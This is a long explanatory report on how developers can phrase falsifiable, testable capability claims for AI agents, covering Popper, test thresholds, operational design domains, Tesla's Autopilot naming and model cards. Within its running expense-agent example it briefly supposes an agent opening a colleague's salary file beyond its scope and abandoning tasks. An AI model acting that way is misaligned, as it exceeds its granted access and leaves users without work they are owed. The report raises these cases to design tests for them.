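# Writing falsifiable capability claims for general-purpose AI agents

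## What a capability claim says and what would refute it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, tools and permissions that let it carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files, filling in forms and sending messages. A general-purpose agent is one that its developer offers for an open-ended range of tasks. A capability claim is a developer's statement that a system can, or cannot, do a certain kind of task. Developers make these claims on sales pages, in technical documents and through test scores. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation, named in advance, would show it to be false.

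People who want capability claims to be checkable disagree about what form the claims should take. Some want developers to state the conditions under which an agent works. Others favour standard documents, scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), or evidence assembled separately for each claim. All of these forms require someone to write a sentence that a test could contradict, which is harder than it looks.

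The claim "our agent handles expense reports" excludes no outcome, so no result, however bad, could contradict it. Suppose a company buys the agent and gives it a month of travel claims. The developer may have an honest reply to every complaint. When the agent books a hotel bill to the wrong department, the developer replies that "handles" never meant getting every field right. When it stops to ask an accountant about a faded receipt, the developer says that asking is part of handling. When it pays a taxi fare twice, the developer suspects the way the company connected it to the payment system, or points out that last week's release fixed the fault.

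The philosopher Karl Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* article retells his example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation, but could have predicted neither. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is incompatible with some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry also quotes him as saying that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Popper was separating science from non-science, but a buyer who wants to test a product description likewise needs the developer to make claims that some possible result would refute, and to specify that result before the test.

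### The system that the claim is about

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The agent repeatedly plans a step, acts on it and observes the result. The model produces the plan. The harness runs this loop, turning the model's output into actions and the results of those actions into new input. It may also include checkpoints where a person has to approve a step. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model tools, memory and outside services. Other writers use "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, and this report uses "harness" for all the software around the model.

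In the expense example, the model reads a receipt and proposes a category, while the harness opens the accounting system, enters the figure and passes back any error message. Without a login to the accounting system, the same model can't file any expenses. An approval step before each payment would probably stop the double taxi fare from being paid.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin use "model" only for the function that takes a list of tokens (fragments of text) and scores each token that might come next. Producing even a sentence also requires a procedure for choosing tokens from the scores, and commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and connections to other programs. Harding and Sharadin count all of these additions as background conditions. They admit that the boundary is largely a convention,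 and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the thing evaluated. For a product, that would include the harness (the software around the model), because the customer receives model and harness together and can usually change only a few settings.

A capability claim can be true or false depending on where the system's boundary is drawn. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output of a certain kind. The model keeps its ability to produce such outputs, but the combined system lacks it. Conversely, a model that doesn't know today's exchange rates can be part of an agent that looks them up. A claim about an agent therefore has to name the whole system, since that is what the customer will run and what a tester can access.

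### "Can", "always" and "at least 90%"

Read literally, "the agent can do X" is an existential statement, meaning that at least one run succeeds. A single success proves it, but no number of failures can refute it, because the next run might succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with unicorns, whose absence from one place doesn't show that they are absent everywhere. The literal claim is also nearly uninformative for software that works partly by chance. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that picks every token at random. It has a minute chance of producing any text, including a flawless expense report, but nobody would call that an ability.

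"The agent always does X" is a universal statement, so a single failure refutes it and no run of successes proves it. This makes the claim falsifiable, but it is almost certainly false for current agents. Reid and colleagues note that language models lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in how an instruction is worded. They distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success that holds up across repeated trials.

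A negative claim, such as "The agent cannot do X", means that every run fails, so one success refutes it. A developer who publishes such a claim about a dangerous task runs a real risk of being proved wrong if somebody tries hard to make the agent succeed. Testers call this effort elicitation.

Most useful claims about agents instead take the form *the agent succeeds on at least a share p of tasks drawn from population D under conditions C*. Strictly speaking, no result contradicts such a claim. If an agent's true success rate is 90% and its runs are independent, ten failures in a row are still possible, with a probability of 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. Popper recognized this problem in his own theory and addressed it with a methodological rule that investigators agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out.

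Improbability alone does not make a result refute a claim. If the same agent attempts 100 tasks, even the most likely count, exactly 90 successes, comes up only about 13% of the time, and any exact sequence of successes and failures is far rarer. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed that the refuting results be those that would be most probable if the hypothesis were false. For an "at least" claim, these are the low counts, so the rule is to draw *n* tasks at random from D, count the successes, and treat the claim as refuted if the count falls below *k*. The choice of *n* and *k* trades the risk of rejecting a true claim against the risk of passing a false one, and how large *n* must be depends on how much of each risk the parties will accept. Philosophers and statisticians have never agreed on a single correct threshold, but a buyer and a developer can use their own if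 they fix it before the first run.

Anyone who sets *k* after seeing the results can choose it to suit them. Rubin (2025) similarly describes the purpose of preregistration, the practice of recording a plan before the test, as exposing choices that bias the outcome, which a more precise plan does better. A rule fixed in advance can still be too lenient. "Refuted if all 100 tasks fail" is a definite rule, but nearly any agent would pass it. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) argues that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. By that standard, a sales demonstration on three reports chosen by the developer is very little evidence, even if all three come out right.

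### Blaming something other than the agent

A developer whose agent has fallen below the line can still blame an assumption behind the test instead of the capability claim. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* entry explains, a physicist derives a prediction from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including ones about the instruments and the surroundings. If hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply observation O, and O does not occur, then H and A are not both true, but the experiment does not show which is at fault.

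It is sometimes right to blame the auxiliary assumptions, A, for a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury, postulating a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet existed, and Mercury's orbit was explained only later, by Einstein's general relativity.

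Tests of AI systems rest on many such assumptions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against reading one failed item as a failure of capability, because the cause could be an unstable output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the answer-extraction software. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates because it had changed how it formatted its code and the scoring rule could not handle the new format. So the expense agent's developer may well be right to blame the payment connection, but the customer has no way to tell.

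A developer can make a capability claim falsifiable by including the test setup in it. Suppose the developer claims that a particular model, in a specified harness and with specified permissions, will reach a stated rate under a specified scoring procedure. This claim covers both the model's capability and the assumptions about the setup, so missing the stated rate refutes it, whichever part was at fault. The developer can still investigate which part failed.

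Conditions that the customer has to supply need more care, because the developer can use them to explain away failures. No failure can refute the claim "succeeds on 90% of reports when the receipts are legible" if the developer may decide after the run which receipts were legible. The tester must be able to check the condition before the run, for instance by having two clerks read out every amount on a receipt and dropping the receipt if they disagree.

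Even then, somebody has to judge whether a given report was wrong. Popper acknowledged that testing has to stop at statements that investigators agree to accept. He compared this to a jury's verdict, which follows a procedure and can be appealed. Before testing an agent, the developer and the tester can agree on who scores the reports and what makes a run void.

### What a model would do if it tried

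Writing the setup into the claim conflicts with the common intuition that a system has an ability whether or not the setup brings it out. Harding and Sharadin develop this intuition into a definition, using the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct guess doesn't show that he can, because an ability requires reliable success. Kevin may fail in bad light and still have the ability, so competence differs from performance. And if he has memorised which of the test vases are fakes, his perfect score is coincidental and doesn't show that he can detect forgeries.

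Simplified, their answer is that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. A model "tries" to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output. They propose testing this by checking that the output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same otherwise. A model that answers 57 to "what is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will fail the first check.

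The test also works well for expense reports. An agent that approves everything will score 100% on a set of reports that all deserve approval. The decision should change if the tester raises one hotel bill above the company's limit, but not if they reorder the receipts.

The full definition has a gap when it is used for public claims, though. It requires only that there *exists some set of background conditions* under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. If an outsider tests five ways of instructing the model and all of them fail, a developer can reply that a sixth might work. Any failure can be excused this way, so the claim is as hard to refute as a bare claim that the model "can" do the task. A developer could also excuse refusals and abandoned tasks by saying the model wasn't trying, since Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that do not count as attempts. Harding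 and Sharadin guard against this abuse by requiring a preregistered test of trying and by warning against conclusions from a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries. But when an agent abandons a report, its buyer is still left without a filed report, so the abandoned task should count as a failure.

The definition still serves its purpose as an account of what models are able to do. It also suits safety claims, where the worry is that some untested conditions will bring out a dangerous ability. For products, Harding and Sharadin describe a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability. The evaluator fixes the tasks and conditions that the model will meet in use, and varies only what a user could vary. Kevin, for example, might do his job well at an auction house that only ever shows him vases he has memorised. A test can refute a developer's claim about this narrower kind of ability.

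### The parts of a complete claim

Measurement theory, which social scientists developed for contested concepts such as democracy, helps with wording a claim. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators of AI systems too often go straight from a vague concept to a test, without explicitly defining the concept in terms of something observable. Until the developer has said what "handled" looks like in a finished report, people who dispute the score are disagreeing about what the word means.

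*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes measurement tasks with a template in which one measures the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. One of its examples is the average (amount) performance (concept) of a tutoring system on test questions (instances) from a Korean university entrance exam (population). For the expense agent, one could measure the share (amount) of individual reports with their receipts (instances) that it files correctly (concept), among all the reports that a certain kind of company receives in a year (population).

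Chouldechova and colleagues insist that all four slots need definition, and the expense case shows why. An instance could be the finished report alone or the full record of the agent's actions, and only the record would show that the agent had opened a colleague's salary file. The population matters as much. The researchers point out that a sample of deliberately hostile queries will vastly overstate how often a search engine produces stereotypes in ordinary use. A sample of tidy reports would likewise overstate an expense agent's ability.

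The template describes a measurement, and its designers say it gives no guidance on which decisions the result should inform. To turn a measurement into a falsifiable claim, the developer also has to specify the system, the circumstances and a threshold. The claim in the expense example has needed eight parts so far.

| Part | What the developer states | Excuse left open without it |
|---|---|---|
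| System version | Model, harness, tools and settings | "The current release does better" |
| Task population | Which tasks count, and how to draw a sample | "Those reports were not typical" |
| Conditions | Inputs, connected software, permissions | "The customer set it up wrongly" |
| Human role | Who may step in, and when | "An accountant should have caught that" |
| Success test | What a correct result is, and who judges it | "It was close enough" |
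| Rate | Lowest share of successes, with the rule for refuting it | "Nobody promised perfection" |
| Budget | Time, money and attempts for each task | "One more try would have done it" |
| Date | When the tests took place, and how long the claim stands | "It was true when we wrote it" |

The number of attempts an agent is allowed can greatly change its reported success rate. If an agent succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. A developer who reports the 97% without the number of attempts is claiming little more than that the agent "can" do the task, and the customer still has to find a good report among the ten.

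The rate is also ambiguous. A figure of 90% could mean that the agent gets each report right nine times in ten, or that it always gets nine kinds of report right and never the tenth. The difference matters to a company whose reports are mostly of the tenth kind, because in the second case the agent would fail on most of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining capability separately for each problem. A model has the capability only if its probability of success on that problem reaches a set threshold, which separates a stable ability from a lucky guess.

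### Four ways of stretching a claim

Stretching a claim means applying it to more tasks, conditions or system versions than its evidence covers. People can do this to a well-written claim after publication, often without lying.

The easiest way to overstate a test result is to widen the tasks. A developer tests the agent on domestic travel expenses, and the sales page reads "finance work", with no evidence that other finance tasks are similar. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin's success with Yuan dynasty vases is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two are alike, and someone has to show that they are.

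A developer can also keep the same tasks but change the system. For example, it might publish the success rate of its largest model, run with a generous budget, while customers on the standard plan get a smaller model. Or it might update the model in March and leave January's figure on the page. The agent's name stays the same in both cases, so the claim has to identify the version as well as the product.

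Loosening the success test is harder to spot because the number can stay the same. If "files 90% of reports with no correction" becomes "helps with 90% of reports", a report counts as a success even when an accountant rewrites half the entries. The role the claim gives to the human often changes too.

The last way is to add exceptions after a failure. The agent misses its claimed rate, the developer finds that many of the failures involved handwritten receipts, and the developer then excludes them from the claim. This may be reasonable. Popper allowed scientists to rescue a theory with a new assumption if the assumption led to new predictions that could fail. The assumption of an eighth planet, for example, led to a prediction of where astronomers would find it. He objected to rescues that predicted nothing, and accused Marxists of this for blaming the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries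 without specifying what these people had done or what would follow from it. By the same standard, a developer may exclude handwritten receipts by conceding that the old claim was false, publishing a new one with its own date, and testing it on reports that the agent has not yet seen. An exception for "unusual receipts" would excuse any failure if there were no way to tell beforehand which receipts are unusual.

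## The case for declaring operating conditions

A developer can fairly exclude handwritten receipts from a claim about its agent if it announces the exclusion before anyone buys the agent. Engineers who build self-driving cars routinely state the roads, weather and traffic a car is designed for, and judge the car by how it drives in those conditions. Some safety researchers want developers of general-purpose AI to state the conditions in which a system works before they state how well it works.

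### The operational design domain in driving

Engineers call the stated conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. The standard definition is in J3016, which SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, uses to sort driving automation into six levels. It defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) explains that Level 0 has no automation and so needs no domain, Levels 1 to 4 work within one, and Level 5 has an unlimited domain. Advertising a general-purpose agent without stating any conditions therefore amounts to a Level 5 claim.

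The SAE definition doesn't specify which conditions to list. ISO 34503, an international standard, groups them into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). ASAM's *OpenODD*, a concept for a language for describing such domains, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather. ASAM, a standards body of carmakers and their suppliers, wants the description to be machine-readable and every condition to be measurable and verifiable, so that a program can check whether a recorded drive took place inside the domain.

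Nobody can list everything a road might hold, so ASAM asks only for completeness relative to an agreed vocabulary. The description must place every attribute in the vocabulary either inside or outside the domain. The writer must also choose a default for whatever the description leaves out. A restrictive default treats anything unlisted as outside the domain, and a permissive one treats it as inside. The restrictive default is the cautious choice for safety, but in a capability claim it lets the developer disown any failure that involved something unlisted.

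The domain describes the conditions the car was designed for, and actual conditions may differ from these at any moment, for instance when it starts to rain. ASAM wants sharp boundaries partly so that the car can begin a fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping safely, when it crosses one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that a system which must disengage outside its domain has to recognise whether it is inside, and that engineers need good evidence that it can.

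### Failures inside and outside the boundary

Suppose the developer of the expense agent claims that it correctly files at least 90% of reports that have no more than 20 receipts, all printed, in English or Spanish, and in a single currency. The developer also claims that the agent passes every other report to an accountant. A clerk can check each condition before the agent starts, so every report counts for or against one of the two claims.

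| Report | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Files it correctly | Counts for the 90% claim |
| Inside the domain | Files it wrongly or passes it on | Counts against the 90% claim |
| Outside the domain | Passes it to an accountant | Counts for the boundary claim |
| Outside the domain | Files it, correctly or not | Counts against the boundary claim |

If the developer made only the first claim, a failure outside the domain would count as the customer's misuse and would not refute the claim. That is reasonable when the customer can easily tell what falls outside the domain. But a company that forwards its receipts unread relies on the agent to notice a handwritten page, and only the second claim covers this.

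A narrow domain can also make an agent look more useful than it is. Suppose a company has 200 reports in a month, 160 of them inside the domain, and the agent files 148 of those 160 correctly (92.5%), so the first claim passes. If the agent also files the other 40 and gets only 10 right, the boundary claim fails and the agent has filed 158 of the 200 correctly, or 79%. Before buying, the company would want to know what share of its reports the domain covers. ASAM intends its format to support such counts, which it calls exposure.

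### A declared envelope for general models

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI systems, including general models such as GPT-3. She objected that most audits of algorithms examined a system's general properties without considering where people would use it. She argued that without an operational design domain, a general model's risk is "intractable" to evaluate because the model has too many possible applications, each with its own risks.

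Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where a regulator gives a type certificate to a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator has a standard procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf concludes that insisting on evaluating general models for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive, and asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The comparison is a good reason to distrust blanket claims. It is less helpful for a product that buyers want mainly because they can use it for things nobody has listed, since aircraft makers don't sell anything like that.

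Khlaaf divides an AI system's domain into five categories. Application is the field of use, similar to the "intended use" entry on a model card. Users are everyone involved, from the customer to the people who label training data. Vector is the route by which a hazard can arise or spread, such as training data, a sensor or an interface. Protected characteristics include race, disability and language, and assets include money, data and computing power. For a chosen application, assessors go through the combinations, record the hazards they find, and rank each by severity and likelihood. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because some groups are missing from its training data.

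The categories would help someone write a capability claim, but each needs more detail than a risk assessment calls for.

| Category | Entry for the expense agent | What a capability claim would add |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Finance | Which reports count, with limits that a clerk can check |
| Users | Employees, an accountant | When the accountant may step in, and how to score it |
| Vector | Uploaded receipts, the link to the payment system | File types, software versions and permissions |
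| Protected characteristics | Language, disability | A success rate for each group as well as overall |
| Assets | Company money, salary files | Spending limits and files that the agent may not open |

None of the five has a place for the system version, the test of success, the rate, the budget or the date. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to later research, so an assessor could complete her template without measuring how often the system works. This is acceptable in a method for finding hazards. She insists that safety is separate from whether a system does what its makers intended, and an expense agent could file 95% of reports correctly while exposing the salary files.

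### A domain of at most two coin flips

A language model can have a sharply defined domain if the task is simple enough. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes one for a coin puzzle. The coin starts heads up, a short text describes who flips it and who doesn't, and the model has to determine whether the coin is still heads up. The domain consists of texts with at most two flips. This domain is close to ideal for testing, because a program can count the flips before the run and work out the right answer.

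In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved puzzles in the prompt and then a new one to solve. Chain-of-thought prompts included step-by-step reasoning for the solved puzzles, while standard prompts included only the answers. A new puzzle was "in-domain" if it had as many steps as the solved ones and "out-of-domain" if it had more. With chain-of-thought prompts, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved almost all the in-domain puzzles. On out-of-domain puzzles, standard prompts failed, and chain-of-thought prompts did better but fell short of the in-domain results.

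Wei and colleagues were studying whether models could go beyond the examples in the prompt, and did not present the two-step limit as a promise about where the model works. They also counted *potential* flips, meaning every person in the text who either flips the coin or leaves it alone, whereas Mock and colleagues refer only to flips. A text that names four people, two of whom flip the coin, is therefore inside the domain as Mock and colleagues describe it but outside the domain as Wei and colleagues do. A developer and a tester could disagree about whether a failure falls inside the domain even when, as here, a single whole number defines it.

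The limit is also out of date. *Chain of Draft* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 generated coin puzzles with four people each. The models got 73.2% and 85.2% right when they had to answer at once, but both got every puzzle right when they reasoned step by step. A developer who kept the old limit would have excluded puzzles that these newer models solved perfectly. Raising the limit to four people would have been right only for models that were allowed to reason. A domain therefore needs a date, a system version and settings, just as a success rate does.

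### Requests without agreed dimensions

Most requests to a general-purpose agent have no measurable property like a number of flips. Mock and colleagues themselves say that it is "practically impossible" to define the kind of domain that cars have for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They mean that nobody can systematically describe the possible inputs. This is the main objection to declaring operating conditions for agents, and it is serious.

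Operating conditions for an agent are hard to state precisely because there is no agreed unit for how vague a request is or how much background knowledge it assumes, whereas a road engineer can state rainfall in millimetres per hour and the radius of a curve in metres. If a developer writes "routine office requests", testers can't tell exactly which requests are included. The developer could use only properties that a program can measure, such as language, length and file type, but these are poor guides to difficulty. "Book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Monday" and "Decide which of our Lisbon suppliers to drop" are about equally long, but the second is harder. Narrowing the domain until all its tasks are alike would solve the problem, but it would exclude most of what people buy a general-purpose agent for.

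Agents also change their own circumstances as they work. A report may be inside the domain when the agent opens it, but the agent may then follow a link to a hotel's website and reach a login page in Japanese. Cars also leave their domains midway, but their designers know roughly what conditions a car will encounter after leaving a motorway. An agent's declaration must specify whether the conditions have to hold only at the start or throughout the run. If they have to hold throughout, a tester needs a record of what the agent did and saw.

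### Smaller domains

Mock and colleagues respond to the problem by giving up on assessing the foundation model as a whole. They argue that it is impossible to verify that a model "can do everything", but that the developer of a particular application can define its task and the inputs it accepts. Khlaaf's one assessment per intended use follows the same reasoning. For claims about agents, this would mean one testable declaration for expense reports, another for booking flights, and so on. "General-purpose" would then mean only the declared uses, and a buyer should treat any other use as untested.

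Even a single use may be too varied for one declaration. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest *micro-ODDs*, very small domains that each have a suitable safety mechanism. Forward radar and emergency braking might protect a car in dense traffic, while longer-range cameras could control its speed on a highway. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the mechanism. The same could be done for expenses, with one procedure for printed receipts in a single currency and another for mixed currencies. But the arrangement depends on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think that recognising a driving situation is fairly simple, and perhaps possible without AI. Classifying a short, carelessly worded request is probably harder, so the developer would also have to claim and test a success rate for the classification.

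Even specialists are unsure how small a domain should be. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, notes that engineers have no guidance on the right level of detail. It describes starting with a small domain and expanding it over time. This approach suits capability claims well, as long as the developer tests each expansion before announcing it.

### Domains drawn from data

Instead of choosing the limits by hand, engineers can derive them from records of real operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center and tried it on synthetic data and an aviation case. Each recorded situation known to belong in the domain becomes an anchor point. Around each anchor, a function gives any new situation *x* an affinity between 0 and 1,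 which falls as *x* gets further away. With *N* anchors, the method combines the separate affinities α₁, α₂ and so on into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If one anchor gives a situation an affinity of 0.5, another gives 0.4 and the rest give almost 0, the total is about 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. The situation counts as inside if its total reaches a threshold. Situations known to be outside must have totals below a second, lower threshold. If one of them has too high a total, the method shrinks the function that contributes most to it until the total falls below that second threshold.

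A program can check the resulting boundary, even if its shape is too complicated for an expert to write down. But the method describes every situation as a list of continuous numbers, such as altitude and speed. An expense report has a few of these, including its total and its number of receipts. To represent the wording of a request, a developer could use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. These lists typically contain 512 numbers or more, according to Mock and colleagues. A tester could still use software to check whether a request was inside such a boundary, but a buyer couldn't tell from reading the boundary what the developer was promising.

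The method of Christensen and colleagues, which uses the records to decide which conditions belong in the domain, can also become circular. If a developer draws the boundary around the agent's recorded successes, the agent will have a perfect record inside its domain by construction. The boundary may still be a good guess at where the agent works, but only new tasks can show whether it is.

A list of conditions also leaves out how often each one occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer promises 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both tests stay within the domain of cat and dog pictures, but the first supports the claim and the second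 contradicts it. If the pictures matched Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the domain. The developer divides it into classes, ideally until the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each class, estimates how common each class is, and draws test cases in those proportions. A buyer who knows the success rate for each class can also recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of classes. Wiesbrock concedes that such a fine division is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the frequencies is better than none. For expense reports, a company could estimate the frequencies from last year's files. For an agent that takes any request, the mix will differ between customers and may change once people discover what the agent is good at, so a developer could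 at best publish the mix it assumed.

### Job descriptions for agents

In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) describes the agent's position, as an employer would for a recruit, instead of trying to describe all possible inputs. An *agentic job description* has five parts. The mission is the result the agent must bring about. The workplace lists the systems and tools it may use. The scope sets its authority, including what it must never do, and the operational context lists the manuals and past cases it should consult. The evaluation method specifies what evidence proves that the job is done.

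This answers part of the objection. A developer who can't list every request may still be able to list every system the agent can reach. Forbidden actions are also easy to test for, since one attempt to open the salary files shows that the agent went beyond its scope. Park also doesn't count a task as complete just because the agent has completed a command. After booking a train, the agent has to look for something like a confirmation email, and then a person or a separate checking program has to approve the result, because "the executor does not approve their own work".

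Another part of the proposal makes claims harder to refute. A request such as "prepare for a business trip" is too vague to specify in advance, so Park has the agent turn it into a precise specification when the work begins, using company rules and earlier cases. If the tester then compares the result with that specification, an agent that misreads the request as "book a hotel" and books one would pass. The tester needs a separate account of what the person wanted, written before the run. The five parts also leave no obvious place for a success rate. Park applies the scheme to business travel and industrial equipment management, and describes these cases as a conceptual proof.

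### How engineers write domains in practice

All these proposals assume that engineers can write a good domain when the subject allows it. Heyn and colleagues asked 13 people who work on automated driving, most of them at car-parts suppliers and carmakers, how they do it. The interviewees described a rather unsettled practice. One starts with the uses that the customer wants and looks for the conditions in which they occur. Another starts with a domain, derives the uses from it, and then adjusts each to fit the other. Carmakers, and even teams within one carmaker, differ on what a domain should contain.

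Several of the complaints bear directly on testing. Engineers make assumptions about the surroundings without recording them, so the people who build the software can't tell them from facts. Nobody has a standard way to show that a domain is complete. Specifications include phrases such as "good weather conditions" without defining them. Some developers respond by making the domain too small. The study is small and dates from 2022, before ISO 34503 came out, so its complaints about missing standards may be partly out of date. But a standard vocabulary doesn't make anyone write down their assumptions. Suppliers and carmakers at least share decades of practice in describing roads, while the developer of a model and the company that builds an expense agent on it have no such shared practice for office work.

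Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise a more basic objection, that people describe a domain in terms that matter to people, such as fog, rain and road markings, while a machine-learning system works on arrays of numbers and may divide the world up differently. Fog may not impair the system, but one of their pictures shows street art on a building that an image-recognition program has labelled as a bus. They argue that refining the human description will "at best" fill a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the model to find out where it works, though they are unsure whether this is feasible.

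An expense agent could have similar blind spots. It might fail on receipts from one chain of cafés because of the way the chain prints its totals, and no developer would think of listing that. The claim would still be refutable, because these failures would count against it, but declaring a domain doesn't guarantee that a test will find them. If the café's receipts appear in 1% of reports and the agent always fails on those, a random sample of 100 reports has a 37% chance of containing none. The agent could pass the test and still fail every time for an employee who has lunch there.

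### Tesla's manual and its product names

A developer can carefully state a system's operating conditions and then advertise the system as if they did not exist. Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" features are Level 2 systems, which steer, brake and accelerate while a person supervises. Tesla's manuals say this, and for years they described Autopilot's steering function as intended for highways with controlled access. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when a car on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway with ordinary junctions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to their intended conditions. Tesla later replied that limits of this kind don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. On that view, a crash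 on the wrong sort of road never counts against the system, because it is always misuse.

The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving implied a much wider range of operating conditions than the manuals did. In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising, citing both names and a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. The website also said that the features required active supervision, but the department argued that a disclaimer does not cure a misleading claim it contradicts. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

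In December 2025 the California department adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading, and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing and avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not be suspended. The manual had always included the warnings, but it took a regulator with power over Tesla's sales more than three years to bring the advertising closer to them. A developer who calls an agent "general-purpose" on the sales page and lists its operating conditions in an appendix is similarly separating a broad claim from its limits. The declaration should appear wherever the claim does. If it doesn't, a tester should be free to test the broader claim.

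## The case for standard documents: model cards, system cards and agent cards

Tesla kept its broad claim in a product name and the limits in a manual. A standard document puts both in one place, under headings that every developer uses, so readers know where to look for the limits and notice if they are missing. AI developers have had such a format since 2019, and researchers and companies have added several more.

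### The model card's nine sections

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works. Their precedent was the datasheet for electronic components, which describes how a part performs under different test conditions.

The card has nine sections. *Model details* identifies the developer, date and version. *Intended use* covers the users and tasks the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope. *Factors* lists whatever might change the model's performance, such as the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. *Metrics* explains how the developer measured performance, while *evaluation data* and *training data* describe the data used to test and train the model. The results go under *quantitative analyses*, followed by *ethical considerations*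 and *caveats and recommendations*.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by group, by condition, and by combinations of these, because an average can hide a serious failure. One of their two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The smiles it reported were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed.

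The form also makes some omissions visible. Under *factors*, the developer lists the "relevant" factors, which could foreseeably affect performance, and the "evaluation" factors, which the tests covered, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, the relevant factors include race, skin type, camera and lighting, but the evaluation factors are only gender and age. In a free-form announcement the developer could have left out race, and few readers would have noticed. This is the best argument for a standard document, although the form reveals an untested factor only if the developer thought of it and was willing to list it.

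The other sample card compares two versions of a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The testers put different identity terms into the same template sentences. Version 1 performed badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed more evenly across them. With both sets of results, a reader can check a developer's claim that the current release does better.

A developer can still fill in a card misleadingly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and thought it unlikely that cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misrepresentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models. This gives developers some incentive to write cards, but not necessarily accurate ones, since an inaccurate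 card may also attract downloads.

### System cards

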